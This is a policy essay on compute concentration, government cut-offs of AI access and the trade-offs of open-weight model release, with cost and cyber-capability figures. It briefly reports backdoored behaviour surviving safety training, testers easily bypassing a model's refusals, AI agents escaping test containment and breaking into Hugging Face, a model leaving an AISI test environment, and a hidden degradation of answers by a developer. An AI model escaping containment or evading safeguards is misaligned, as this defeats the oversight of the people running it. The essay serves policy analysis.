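Britain is a rich country with excellent researchers, but Isambard-AI, the supercomputer at the centre of its current public AI capacity, draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. The government plans to expand public AI computing twentyfold by 2030. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that countries starting from nothing can't realistically train frontier models. However, a country could run good existing models on machines it controls for tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars. An order like the one in June would then weaken its services without stopping them.

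The two authors compare frontier AI with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe, though an ally, spent billions on its own system, Galileo. If the comparison holds, repeated cut-offs would eventually weaken American control by giving other countries a reason to build alternatives. Building them would be slow and expensive, and a frontier model goes out of date much faster than a satellite.

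Dependent countries have some leverage, because American companies need ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan. But if the Dutch government blocked exports of chipmaking machines, the chips already in American data centres would keep running for years, whereas Anthropic's foreign customers lost access to its models almost at once. American developers also earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which gives them a reason to lobby against further cut-offs.

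Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that they are generalising from one episode and that access returned within weeks, but they expect governments to reuse a tool that has worked. That seems to me a sound working assumption for planners, though the quick reversal also suggests that Washington found the cut-off damaging to its own interests. China could likewise cut off access to its own companies' future models.

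### Can courts and rules keep up?

Concentrated compute makes it easier for a government both to oversee AI companies lawfully and to give them arbitrary orders. If a legislature passed a clear rule about dangerous models, a handful of companies would be easy to inspect, but the government could also send secret orders to all of them. The number of companies makes little difference to whether a government uses this power well, so safeguards against abuse have to come from elsewhere.

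The June order met some of the standards Sastry and colleagues had proposed. It applied to only two very capable models, and a tool for breaking into computers may be the kind of danger that justifies acting in advance. But officials published no criteria, invited no comments beforehand, and restored access selectively, starting with trusted partners.

Courts examined the Pentagon's ban, and one overturned half of its legal basis, which is more than a company could expect in many countries. But they were slow. The 180-day period for removing Claude from Pentagon systems ended on 2 September, 23 days before the D.C. Circuit ruled, even though the judges had agreed to speed up the case. The June order cut off foreign users of Fable 5 for only 19 days, far less time than most lawsuits take. A later ruling can still restrain future officials, but it can't undo the weeks customers spent without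 access.

Published rules would help more in such cases, because companies and allies would know in advance what could trigger a cut-off and whom they could appeal to. Congress could write these rules into the bill on remote access. If it grants the Commerce Department the power without them, the next letter will have a stronger legal basis, but the public may know no more about the reasons than it did in June.

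## Would open release of model weights spread the power?

The US government's order of June 2026 affected every user of Claude Fable 5 because the model ran only on computers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. A developer cannot switch off an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, even if ordered to. Publishing weights therefore removes the developer's power to cut people off and loosens its control over how the model behaves. It has much less effect on who can afford to train the next model or who owns the chips that run the current one.

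### The case for open weights

Someone who runs her own copy of a model also decides whether its behaviour changes. When xAI edited Grok's instructions in 2025, every user got the new answers at once. The edit would not have reached a copy on someone else's server, whose owner could have read about the change and declined it.

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, argued in his essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that licensing the developers of large models could concentrate power. He reasoned that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model, like a computer, will only do harmless things, so a regulator that insisted on safety would have to keep the full models away from most people. A few companies and state agencies would have them, and everyone else would get limited products. If AI became as powerful as the supporters of licensing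 feared, those few would have enormous power over the rest. Howard preferred to regulate harmful uses instead of development. More capable AI would strengthen his argument, but it would also strengthen the argument that some models are too dangerous to release.

Yann LeCun's argument for open release is about culture. In a thread on X in October 2023, he compared future AI assistants to Wikipedia. He expected them to become the store of human knowledge, and thought they could represent the world's languages and values only if people everywhere contributed. He argued that people won't contribute to a platform they can't inspect or use freely.

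Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is more doubtful that openness would be enough. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he described nine Twitter polls he had run, in each of which most respondents preferred delaying advanced AI by ten years to letting a single group monopolise it. His followers aren't typical of the public, so the polls show little about general opinion. He also thought that a balance in which many AI systems kept one another in check might be unstable. He had seen how hard it was for Ethereum's developers, over years of work, to stop any one program or group from dominating the network.

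Outsiders can also change an open model, including how it answers political questions. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a model called R1 in January 2025 that avoided subjects the Chinese government censors. Within weeks the American search company Perplexity had collected about 40,000 questions on some 300 of these subjects, retrained R1 to answer them and published the result. Nobody outside OpenAI could do this to ChatGPT. However, Perplexity knew which subjects to look for, and a bias hidden on purpose might survive this kind of retraining. The *Sleeper Agents* experiments found that standard safety training failed to remove a behaviour that researchers had planted.

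Open weights can also help defenders. According to Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, in Insider.gr's *Η Nvidia εξαγοράζει τη Hugging Face έναντι 12,9 δισ. δολαρίων*, the company, which runs the main website for sharing open models, used Nvidia's version of a Chinese open model to respond to a cyberattack in the summer of 2026.

Competition is the other large benefit. Open models already help hold down the price of using AI because rival hosts can offer the same model. This competition could also limit bias, at least for people who notice it and are willing to switch.

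### The 2026 industry letter

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from the AI industry to American policymakers dated 24 July, argues that open weights create rivalry among developers, cloud companies and chip makers, and let customers keep control of their data. It calls a small group of closed models "single points of failure", which fairly describes what foreign users of Fable 5 had experienced the month before. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Microsoft coordinated the letter to prevent a government ban or limits on open models.

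The letter acknowledges that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that more people looking at a model will find more of its flaws. Its comparison with open-source software is weaker than it sounds, because a programmer can read source code to see what it does, but nobody can read 2.8 trillion weights that way. Researchers mostly have to test an open model from the outside, as they would a closed one, although they can also study its internal workings and retrain it.

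The version of the open-weights letter on Nvidia's website has 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* notes that the letter appeared four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a plan to ban Chinese models. The article also says that none of the signatories sells access to a closed frontier model, though Microsoft sells OpenAI's models on Azure, and Meta's Muse Spark was closed and close to the frontier when it came out in April.

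The signatories have a lot to gain from open weights. Nvidia makes money whichever model people run, as long as they run it on its GPUs, and thousands of organisations with their own models would each have less bargaining power than five hyperscalers. Cloud companies could rent out machines for open models without paying a developer. Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator back start-ups that need cheap models to build on. The letter also defends distillation (training one model on another's answers), which helps any company trying to catch up with a closed rival.

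The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* argued that the three absent leaders, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, would gain most from a crackdown. But OpenAI had signed by that evening and Google signed the next day, according to News Anyway. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had joined, including Amazon and SpaceX, but not Anthropic. Its absence fits both its view that more capable models need stronger safeguards and its commercial interest, since it sells only closed models. Fortune (2026) adds that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called Chinese open models "excellent", which puts him nearer to Beijing's position than to Anthropic's.

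OpenAI and Google could sign the letter without giving up much, because it doesn't commit anyone to publishing anything. It asks policymakers to expand access to compute for start-ups and researchers, but asks nothing of the companies that own most of that compute.

### How far open models trail

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson estimated for Epoch AI in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. If the lag were years, open weights would do little to spread power. Edwards and Emberson used an index that combines many tests on one scale, where GPT-5 scores 150. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

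For example, Moonshot published Kimi K2.6 on 20 April with a score of 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.5 five months earlier. The plausible range for K2.6 is about 148 to 159, which overlaps with GPT-5.5's range of 155 to 166. The average over several models is therefore more reliable than any single comparison.

In Bogaart and colleagues' newsletter, Epoch describes the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the programmer yaroslavvb (2026) used an index from the company Artificial Analysis and found a similar lag in June. But the more specialised tests listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* show longer lags.

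| What the test measures | Date | Lag of open models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | October 2025 | about 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General ability | January–May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| General ability, another index (GLM-5.2 only) | June 2026 | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| Reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture | September 2026 | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Hacking and computer security | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

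Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, warns that a single figure hides which abilities open models have and which they lack. The table supports this, since a government worried about cyberattacks and a company choosing a chatbot would look at different rows. The figures also count from the day a closed model becomes available, but developers use their new models internally before then and sometimes hold one back, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Their real lead is therefore longer than the table suggests.

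Open models' lag of four to seven months makes little difference to a citizen who wants help understanding a tax bill. It matters more if, as some fear, insiders with exclusive access to the best AI could plan a takeover. Open models would limit the insiders' lead to well under a year. That gives some protection as long as a few months' progress isn't enough to overpower everyone else, but it might be enough if AI systems sped up AI research.

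### What it costs to run Kimi K3

Moonshot stores most of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights at 4 bits, or half a byte, each, which suggests a file of about 1.4 terabytes. Eight B200s, each with 192 gigabytes of memory, have 1,536 gigabytes in total, so the model should fit.

Kimi K3 doesn't quite fit in the memory of eight B200 GPUs. Some parts of the model take more than 4 bits per weight, and the compressed format has to store extra numbers for scaling. The cloud company Hyperstack downloaded the file and measured it at 1,561 gigabytes (*Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference*, 2026). That is about 25 gigabytes more than the eight GPUs can hold, as Spheron, another company that rents GPUs, points out, and users' conversations need memory too.

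K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that most of its weights are divided into separate blocks called experts, and only a few of these are used for each token. According to its Hugging Face page, *Kimi K3*, the model has 896 experts. For each token, it uses 16 of them and computes with about 104 billion weights. This saves a great deal of computation but no memory, because all the experts have to be ready in case the next token needs different ones.

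vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of a popular program for running models, recommends eight B300s, which have 288 gigabytes each, or at least 16 B200s. Older H100s can also do it. Twenty of them would hold the weights, but the software has to divide the model into equal parts, and with Hyperstack's method the smallest number that divides it evenly and fits is 32.

| Model and hardware | Total memory | Price per GPU-hour | Cost for a year |
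|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 on 8 B200s | 1,536 GB | $5.50 | $385,000, but the weights don't fit |
| Kimi K3 on 8 B300s | 2,304 GB | $7.10–17.80 | $498,000–1,247,000 |
| Kimi K3 on 32 H100s | 2,560 GB | $2.00 (spot) | $561,000 |
| Kimi K3 on 16 B200s | 3,072 GB | $5.50 | $771,000 |
| gpt-oss-120b on 1 H100 | 80 GB | $2.74 | $24,000 |

The B300 prices are the lowest and highest that Thunder Compute (2026) found on public price lists in October, and the H100 price is Hyperstack's own. The B200 price is close to the November median of $5.45 that *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) reports for a mixed group of the newest GPUs. None of the figures includes the cost of staff.

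About half a million dollars a year buys a fairly small service. Runpod, which also rents GPUs, recommends a single machine with eight B300s for testing and for internal use by a few people at a time. Hyperstack's 32 H100s accepted up to 49 requests at once, but had room for a total of only about 140,000 tokens of conversation. Split among 49 requests, that is fewer than 3,000 tokens each, or a few pages of text.

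At that cost, a household or a local newspaper could not afford a private copy of K3, but a large university, a city or a medium-sized company could. Twenty universities that shared eight of the cheapest B300s would pay about $25,000 each. Most other users of K3 will pay a hosting company by the token, which costs far less but makes them depend on a provider again.

Much smaller models run on one machine. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and it fits on a single H100 or on a $16,000 workstation GPU that the user can own. The model scores 140.8 on Epoch's index, well above GPT-4o's 129.4 and just below o3-mini, a closed model that OpenAI released six months earlier. Epoch also found in August 2025 that models small enough for a home gaming GPU match the performance of frontier models within a year of their release.

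A small open-weight model is good enough for some political purposes. In persuasion experiments, a small version of Llama became about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o once researchers chose its best replies. A local newspaper with one GPU could search a council's accounts without telling any AI company what it was looking for. But the newspaper could not match a developer that runs millions of copies of a better model.

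### What remains concentrated

David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made the best-known case against expecting too much from openness in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (*Nature*, 2024). They agreed that people can inspect, reuse and adapt an open model, but argued that a company building a competitor also needs data, labour, programming tools, computing power and a way to reach customers, and that large technology companies dominate most of these. Publishing a model can even strengthen its developer, because outsiders improve the developer's tools without pay and get used to working with them.

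Some of this has changed since 2024. Moonshot and other Chinese companies now publish stronger models than Meta's Llama, then the best-known open family. Running the models also depends less on Nvidia. SGLang's *Kimi K3*, a guide to another program for running models, includes instructions for AMD and Huawei chips as well as Nvidia's.

Training is more expensive than running a model, though not always by as much as people assume. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot published in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. If H100s achieve 30% of their rated speed and rent for $2.74 an hour, that comes to

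5.8 × 10²⁴ / (990 × 10¹² × 0.3 × 3,600) × $2.74 ≈ $15 million.

By the same calculation, xAI's Grok 4 would have cost about $1.3 billion, although Epoch calls its estimate for that model speculative. These figures leave out staff, data and failed experiments, which can cost more than the final run. A mid-sized country could still afford to train a model like K2.5, but hardly any organisation could afford a run as large as Grok 4's.

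The low cost of catching up may depend on the leaders' work. An open developer that saves money through distillation, which means training on the answers of closed models, needs someone else to build those models first. It can then stay close behind the leaders without ever overtaking them.

An open model can also come with conditions. For K2 in 2025, Moonshot asked only that very large commercial users display the model's name. The K3 licence goes further and requires companies that sell access to models and have revenue above $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot (Willison, 2026). Interconnected notes that almost every cloud platform that resells models is above that threshold. Moonshot can therefore influence who hosts K3 and on what terms, which weakens the price competition that open weights are supposed to bring.

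Users of a hosted copy may face further rules. Databricks, a data company that offers Kimi models, forbids customers to use the models or their output to build a competing AI system, including by distillation. Databricks also signed the industry letter, which defends distillation as a normal way of improving models. Its terms may simply pass on Moonshot's conditions.

Open releases often include only the weights. The page about K3 on Nvidia's site lists the size of the training data and the methods used to collect and label it as undisclosed. Outsiders therefore can't trace a slant in K3's answers to its source, as is also true of closed models, though they can try to remove the slant with further training.

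Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, argues that governments should provide open weights and public computing together. In his view, open weights alone would leave the power to examine models with whoever owns the GPUs, while public computing alone would make the body that allocates access to closed models the new gatekeeper. His article is an opinion piece without measurements, and the costs above suggest that he is too pessimistic about examining models, since a group of universities could pay for a copy of K3. His argument is stronger for training, because the largest runs cost far more than any public programme for researchers could easily cover.

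### A small group of sponsors

Publishing a strong model means giving away something very expensive to make, and only a handful of companies do it regularly. The leading ones are Chinese, including Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which is also an investor in Moonshot. The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models whose supporters include Howard and Delangue, counts at least five Chinese labs whose open models equal or beat the best from the United States.

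These sponsors can stop releasing weights. Meta, which had given away its Llama models, offered Muse Spark only through its own service. Alibaba has published many of its Qwen models but kept Qwen 3.6 Plus closed. The Chinese government could tell its companies to stop publishing models, and the US government could forbid Americans to use the ones those companies publish.

Existing copies would keep working after either decision, but they would fall further behind the frontier. An open model that is four months behind today will be sixteen months behind in a year if nobody publishes a successor. The protection that open weights give therefore depends on regular new releases, and the people who rely on it cannot make the sponsors continue.

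### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Most developers get open models from Hugging Face. The site hosts more than three million of them and has 18 million users, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). Nvidia confirmed on 3 September 2026 that it had agreed to buy the company.

Lilly (2026) recalls in *It's Official* that Delangue had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia the year before, and has called concentration of power "the biggest risk in AI". Huang promised that Hugging Face would keep supporting every developer's models and every company's chips, and that nobody would have to use Nvidia hardware. He also mentioned the open-weights letter, which he had helped to write.

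Nvidia expects its purchase of Hugging Face to close in the first half of 2027. The US Justice Department has asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources. The questions are part of a wider investigation into Nvidia that began under President Biden and may lead to no action.

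As the site's owner, Nvidia could not recall a model that people had already downloaded, but it could decide which models appear first in a search, how quickly new ones become available and which chips they run best on. Commenters quoted by The Indian Express suspect that models on the site will run fastest on Nvidia's hardware even if the site stays open to everyone. Rival chip designers that use the site to test unreleased products would also have to stop doing so or share information about those products with a company owned by their largest competitor.

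Developers can distribute models outside Hugging Face. Moonshot also offers K3 through ModelScope, a Chinese site run by Alibaba, and anyone can copy a file to another server. But 18 million people are used to Hugging Face, and a developer who wants them to find a new model has to put it there. Nvidia's promises would restrain the company while regulators decide, but they would be stronger as a legally binding condition of the sale.

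### Training without a giant data centre

If volunteers could train a frontier model on machines scattered around the world, open developers would no longer need a rich sponsor. The main obstacle is communication between the machines. In ordinary training, each chip works on its own share of the text, and all the chips then combine their proposed changes to the weights before the next step. For a model with 72 billion weights, at two bytes each, a full set of changes is 144 gigabytes. Sending that over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 19 minutes, while a step in a large data centre takes seconds.

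In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo that needs far less communication. Each site has a complete copy of the model and trains it independently for perhaps 500 steps. The sites then average their changes and start again from the same point. Spread over 500 steps, the 19-minute delay averages about 2.3 seconds per step, and compressing the changes reduces it further.

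The start-up Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, which it finished in November 2024 with computers on three continents. Covenant-72B, completed in early 2026, is probably the largest such run so far. Its participants trained 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens over the internet. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for every token, so the total was about

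6 × 72 × 10⁹ × 1.1 × 10¹² ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations.

| Model | Estimated training operations | Compared with Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² | about one-eighth |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 12 times as many |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | about 140 times |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | about 1,000 times |

Epoch estimated the figures for the last three models. GPT-5 and Grok 4 date from 2025, so the gap to the current frontier is probably larger. Kimi K2.5 is a more realistic target. A distributed run on that scale would be a serious achievement because it would produce a fairly strong open model that no single company could withhold.

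Home computers won't be enough for distributed training on this scale. In a common setup, training takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so each complete copy of a 72-billion-weight model needs more than a terabyte, or at least six Nvidia B200 chips. The organisers must also detect participants who send in faulty or malicious changes, and somebody has to pay for the chips and electricity. Better methods would let independent groups train at a larger scale, but large companies can use the same methods to link their own data centres, so the gap between them might not close.

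### Which powers open weights change

How open weights affect a user depends on whether she runs the model herself or uses somebody else's copy. A hospital that runs K3 on its own machines is free of most of the developer's control. A patient who uses K3 through an app has mostly exchanged one company for another, though she can switch more easily because other companies may offer the same model. People who stay with ChatGPT gain only if competition from open models makes OpenAI lower its prices or treat its users better.

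| Power over users | User runs her own copy | User relies on a hosted copy |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off access to the model | Removed | Weakened, because another host may offer it |
| Change its answers without warning | Removed | Weakened, because users can compare hosts |
| Read questions and answers | Removed on her own machines | Intact, but passes from the developer to the host |
| Build in a slant during training | Weakened, because outsiders can test and retrain the model | Weakened, if a host offers a corrected version |
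| Charge high prices | Weakened, but she still pays for chips | Weakened, unless the licence limits who may host |
| Influence which models people find | Weakened, because she can download from another site | Mostly intact |
| Refuse to sell or rent chips | Intact, except for chips she already owns | Intact, because the host needs chips |
| Withhold the best model or the next one | Intact | Intact |
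| Decide who can train at the frontier | Intact | Intact |

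## Is open release more dangerous than concentrated control?

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses the ability to cut off or mislead the model's users, but it also loses the ability to cut off criminals. Whether that is a good trade depends mainly on what the model can do. Open models that stay well behind the best closed ones probably remove more danger than they add. That judgment doesn't extend to a model that could help someone start an epidemic, because the harm could be enormous and nobody could take the model back.

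### The safety case

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban the people responsible, repair its safeguards and, if necessary, withdraw the model. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models, pointed out in July 2026 that a developer permanently loses these options once the weights are public (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Open models come with some protection, mainly from training the model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often remove it. Safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests of recent open models. DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but the testers got past the refusals with little effort.

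In September 2025, Anthropic's monitoring revealed that a group it believes the Chinese state sponsored was using Claude to spy on about thirty organisations. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and a small number of the break-ins succeeded, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount. Anthropic could ban the accounts and warn the targets. If the group had used a downloaded model, no developer would have seen the activity. But the closed model's safeguards had not stopped the campaign from starting.

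Researchers discussed this dilemma well before capable language models existed. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) wrote that many people were "justifiably afraid" of concentrating the power to create artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things as well as a person. The philosopher Nick Bostrom worried more that developers would rush. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) thought that openness about safety methods and goals would probably be good in both the short and the long run. But openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could make the race to build advanced AI closer, to the point where a developer could win only by skipping any safety measure that caused a delay. A competitor four months behind is enough to make a leading developer hurry its tests, so this risk exists even if no criminal misuses a downloaded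 model.

Amodei set out Anthropic's position in July 2026, in response to the industry's open-weights letter. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese ones, since people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Weaker models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt. He is particularly worried about biology, because a future model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even if everything went well.

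Anthropic's position also suits its business. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, see a risk of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies. Anthropic would have to pass the same tests as open developers, but the tests might burden it less, because it could pass by promising to monitor its users and an open developer could not. Amodei also wants to keep powerful chips out of China, which would further increase the American share of the world's compute.

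The company hasn't been entirely consistent either. Amodei wrote that testing should settle whether open models are riskier. But by November his head of international business, Guillaume Princen, was saying they carry "more risk by definition", according to Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*.

### What the Kimi K3 tests found

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published the weights. Their main test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading closed American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the best open model at hacking.

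K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it six and seven times. On a second test, with 41 real software flaws, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never achieved the most serious result the test measures, whereas the leading closed models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either test.

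The agencies called the results preliminary, and several features of the tests make them hard to apply to real life:

- The testers gave K3 initial access to the network, which a real attacker would have to obtain.
- The network contained a deliberate route to the goal. It had no active defenders, and K3 paid no penalty for setting off alarms.
- The closed models ran with their safeguards switched off, so the comparison shows what they are able to do and not what an ordinary customer can get from them.
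- K3's overall cyber rating comes from one set of 41 tasks, so it is less certain than the ratings of other models.

Ten attempts is also a very small sample. With one success in ten, K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If it is 10%, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. On a real network, though, each failure might alert somebody.

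The agencies concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself if a person directed it and gave it a way in. Many dentists, schools and town councils have networks like this, though a bank with a security team does not. The assessment appeared on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot went ahead with the release. Neither agency could have forced a delay, because Moonshot is based in Beijing.

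### How much danger does a release add?

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, proposes judging open models by their marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what people could already do without it. By this standard, a dangerous ability matters less if criminals already have it. Under the paper's six-step test, an analyst describes the threat, estimates the risk without open models, assesses the existing defences, looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, judges how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties.

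Most studies at the time did not compare the risk from open models with the risk from existing tools such as web search. For example, showing that a chatbot can give facts about a pathogen proves little if a web search gives the same facts. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the research was insufficient to determine how much risk open models added for most kinds of misuse, but they did not conclude that the risk was zero.

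The evidence on cyberattacks is now much stronger. Until 2025, criminals mostly used language models as assistants, for tasks such as writing scam emails or translating. Open models can now carry out long simulated attacks cheaply. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt on its simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for closed models of similar or greater ability. Outside simulations, the security company CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson's Bloomberg article *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

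The CrowdStrike report alone doesn't show that open models add marginal risk, because the hackers might have succeeded with a closed model or ordinary tools. But it is no longer reasonable to assume that open models add almost no risk in cybersecurity. This evidence leaves that assumption largely untested for biology, since AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results.

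The answer also depends heavily on which model K3 is compared with. K3 got six steps further through the simulated attack than GLM-5.2 did. It offered no new ability beyond those of the best closed models, but no company could monitor its users.

A serious flaw in comparing each model only with the last open one is that small increases in danger compound. If five releases in a row each increased some dangerous ability by 20%, the fifth model would be about 2.5 times as capable in that respect as the one before the series began. A regulator using marginal risk would therefore also need a fixed limit, beyond which a model was too dangerous to publish however small the latest increase.

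### How long can secrecy help?

In AISI's tests, the open models GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. If keeping models closed delays public access to a dangerous ability by only half a year, its value depends on what defenders do in that time.

Anthropic offers Mythos Preview to selected organisations for defensive work. Half a year is long enough to repair a web browser and send the new version to most of its users, but far too short to replace all the old equipment in a hospital. The organisations that most need help are also unlikely to be selected.

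Open models help some defenders who can't get access to frontier models. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company relied on open models because it couldn't get access to a sufficiently capable frontier model, according to Philip Rathle, chief technology officer of the software company Neo4j, quoted by Cybernews. Moonshot makes a similar argument about old software that few people check.

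Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that society should focus on resilience instead of trying to keep AI scarce. They point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud, whereas an email filter can check who sent the message and where its links lead. They also warn that restricting AI to a few developers creates single points of failure. The attacks seen so far partly support their argument, since most of them exploited familiar weaknesses such as default passwords and outdated software.

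Anthropic's Amodei replies that broad access might just as easily favour attackers. The evidence doesn't settle the matter for cybersecurity, but he has the better argument on biology, because nobody can update human immune systems quickly.

Closed models have also caused accidents. OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face's systems while running with reduced safeguards in what OpenAI believed was an isolated test. Anthropic reported similar incidents that summer. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the companies' poor containment more than any intent on the models' part. Kimi K3 also got out of one of AISI's test environments, though it didn't attack anyone else's website. These incidents undermine the idea that closed models are safe, but they don't favour open release, since every organisation running an open model would have to contain it properly.

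Thieves can also copy closed weights. Belfield (2024) writes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no AI company in 2024 reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. A company at that level could probably keep out criminal gangs and disloyal employees. A stolen model is as hard to recall as a published one, and after a theft, criminals or a foreign government would have the model while ordinary defenders would not.

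In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks and Perplexity, objects to treating concentration as the safe option. In 2026, Anthropic adopted a policy that could secretly worsen Claude's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing model, and it backed down after researchers complained. Konwinski says the real problem was the company's belief that this was its decision to make. "Good intentions are not a governance system," he writes. He accepts that cyberattacks and biological weapons are serious dangers, and he doesn't want openness regardless of the risks. He proposes a well-funded research commons where scientists could work near the frontier without joining a private lab.

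Anthropic's policy is a useful example because it was a small, hidden change, not a coup or a rigged election. It served the owner's interests, and the company evidently thought it could justify the change.

### Releasing later or releasing less

Publishing weights is irreversible, but a developer can choose when to do it and which abilities to leave in the model. In late 2026 several Chinese companies tried both. That April, AISI had recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability, in the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If open models had stayed four to seven months behind, one with similar abilities would have been expected between August and November.

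During those months Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model with deliberately weaker hacking skills. The company had removed cyber-related material from the training data and practice tasks, while trying to keep the model's general programming ability. It said it did not want its open models to be better at hacking than anything already available, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). Tencent reduced the same abilities in its Hy4 model. Alibaba announced its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Z.ai instead warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it released GLM-5.3 in August.

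Removing dangerous material before training should last longer as a safeguard than teaching a finished model to refuse, because the model never learns the skill. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI security company Fangcun AI, considers it a good balance between cost and effectiveness, according to Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026). But a model that programs well already has much of what hacking requires, and someone with suitable data could try to teach it the rest. Removing the material also makes the model less useful to defenders, who need many of the same skills to find flaws in their own systems.

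DeepSeek made the idea a general policy in December. It will rate each new model for four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of control over AI systems that act by themselves. The table is based on the account in the Russian edition of Inc.

| Tier | Ability in a dangerous area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open models | Standard checks |
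| L2 | Equal to or above the best open models, but below the best closed ones | Further risk assessment and approval by an internal ethics committee, possibly with release in stages |
| L3 | Equal to or above the best closed models in at least one area | Evidence of a sufficient safety margin; otherwise DeepSeek may delay the release, limit some abilities or substitute another model |

The tiers come close to a marginal-risk test, because they compare a new model with what people can already use. They share that test's weakness, which is that if every developer may publish anything slightly better than the last open model, the baseline rises with each release. DeepSeek also judges its own models, and it can still sell access through its website to a model that fails the test for open release. The policy could therefore leave DeepSeek in sole control of its most powerful systems.

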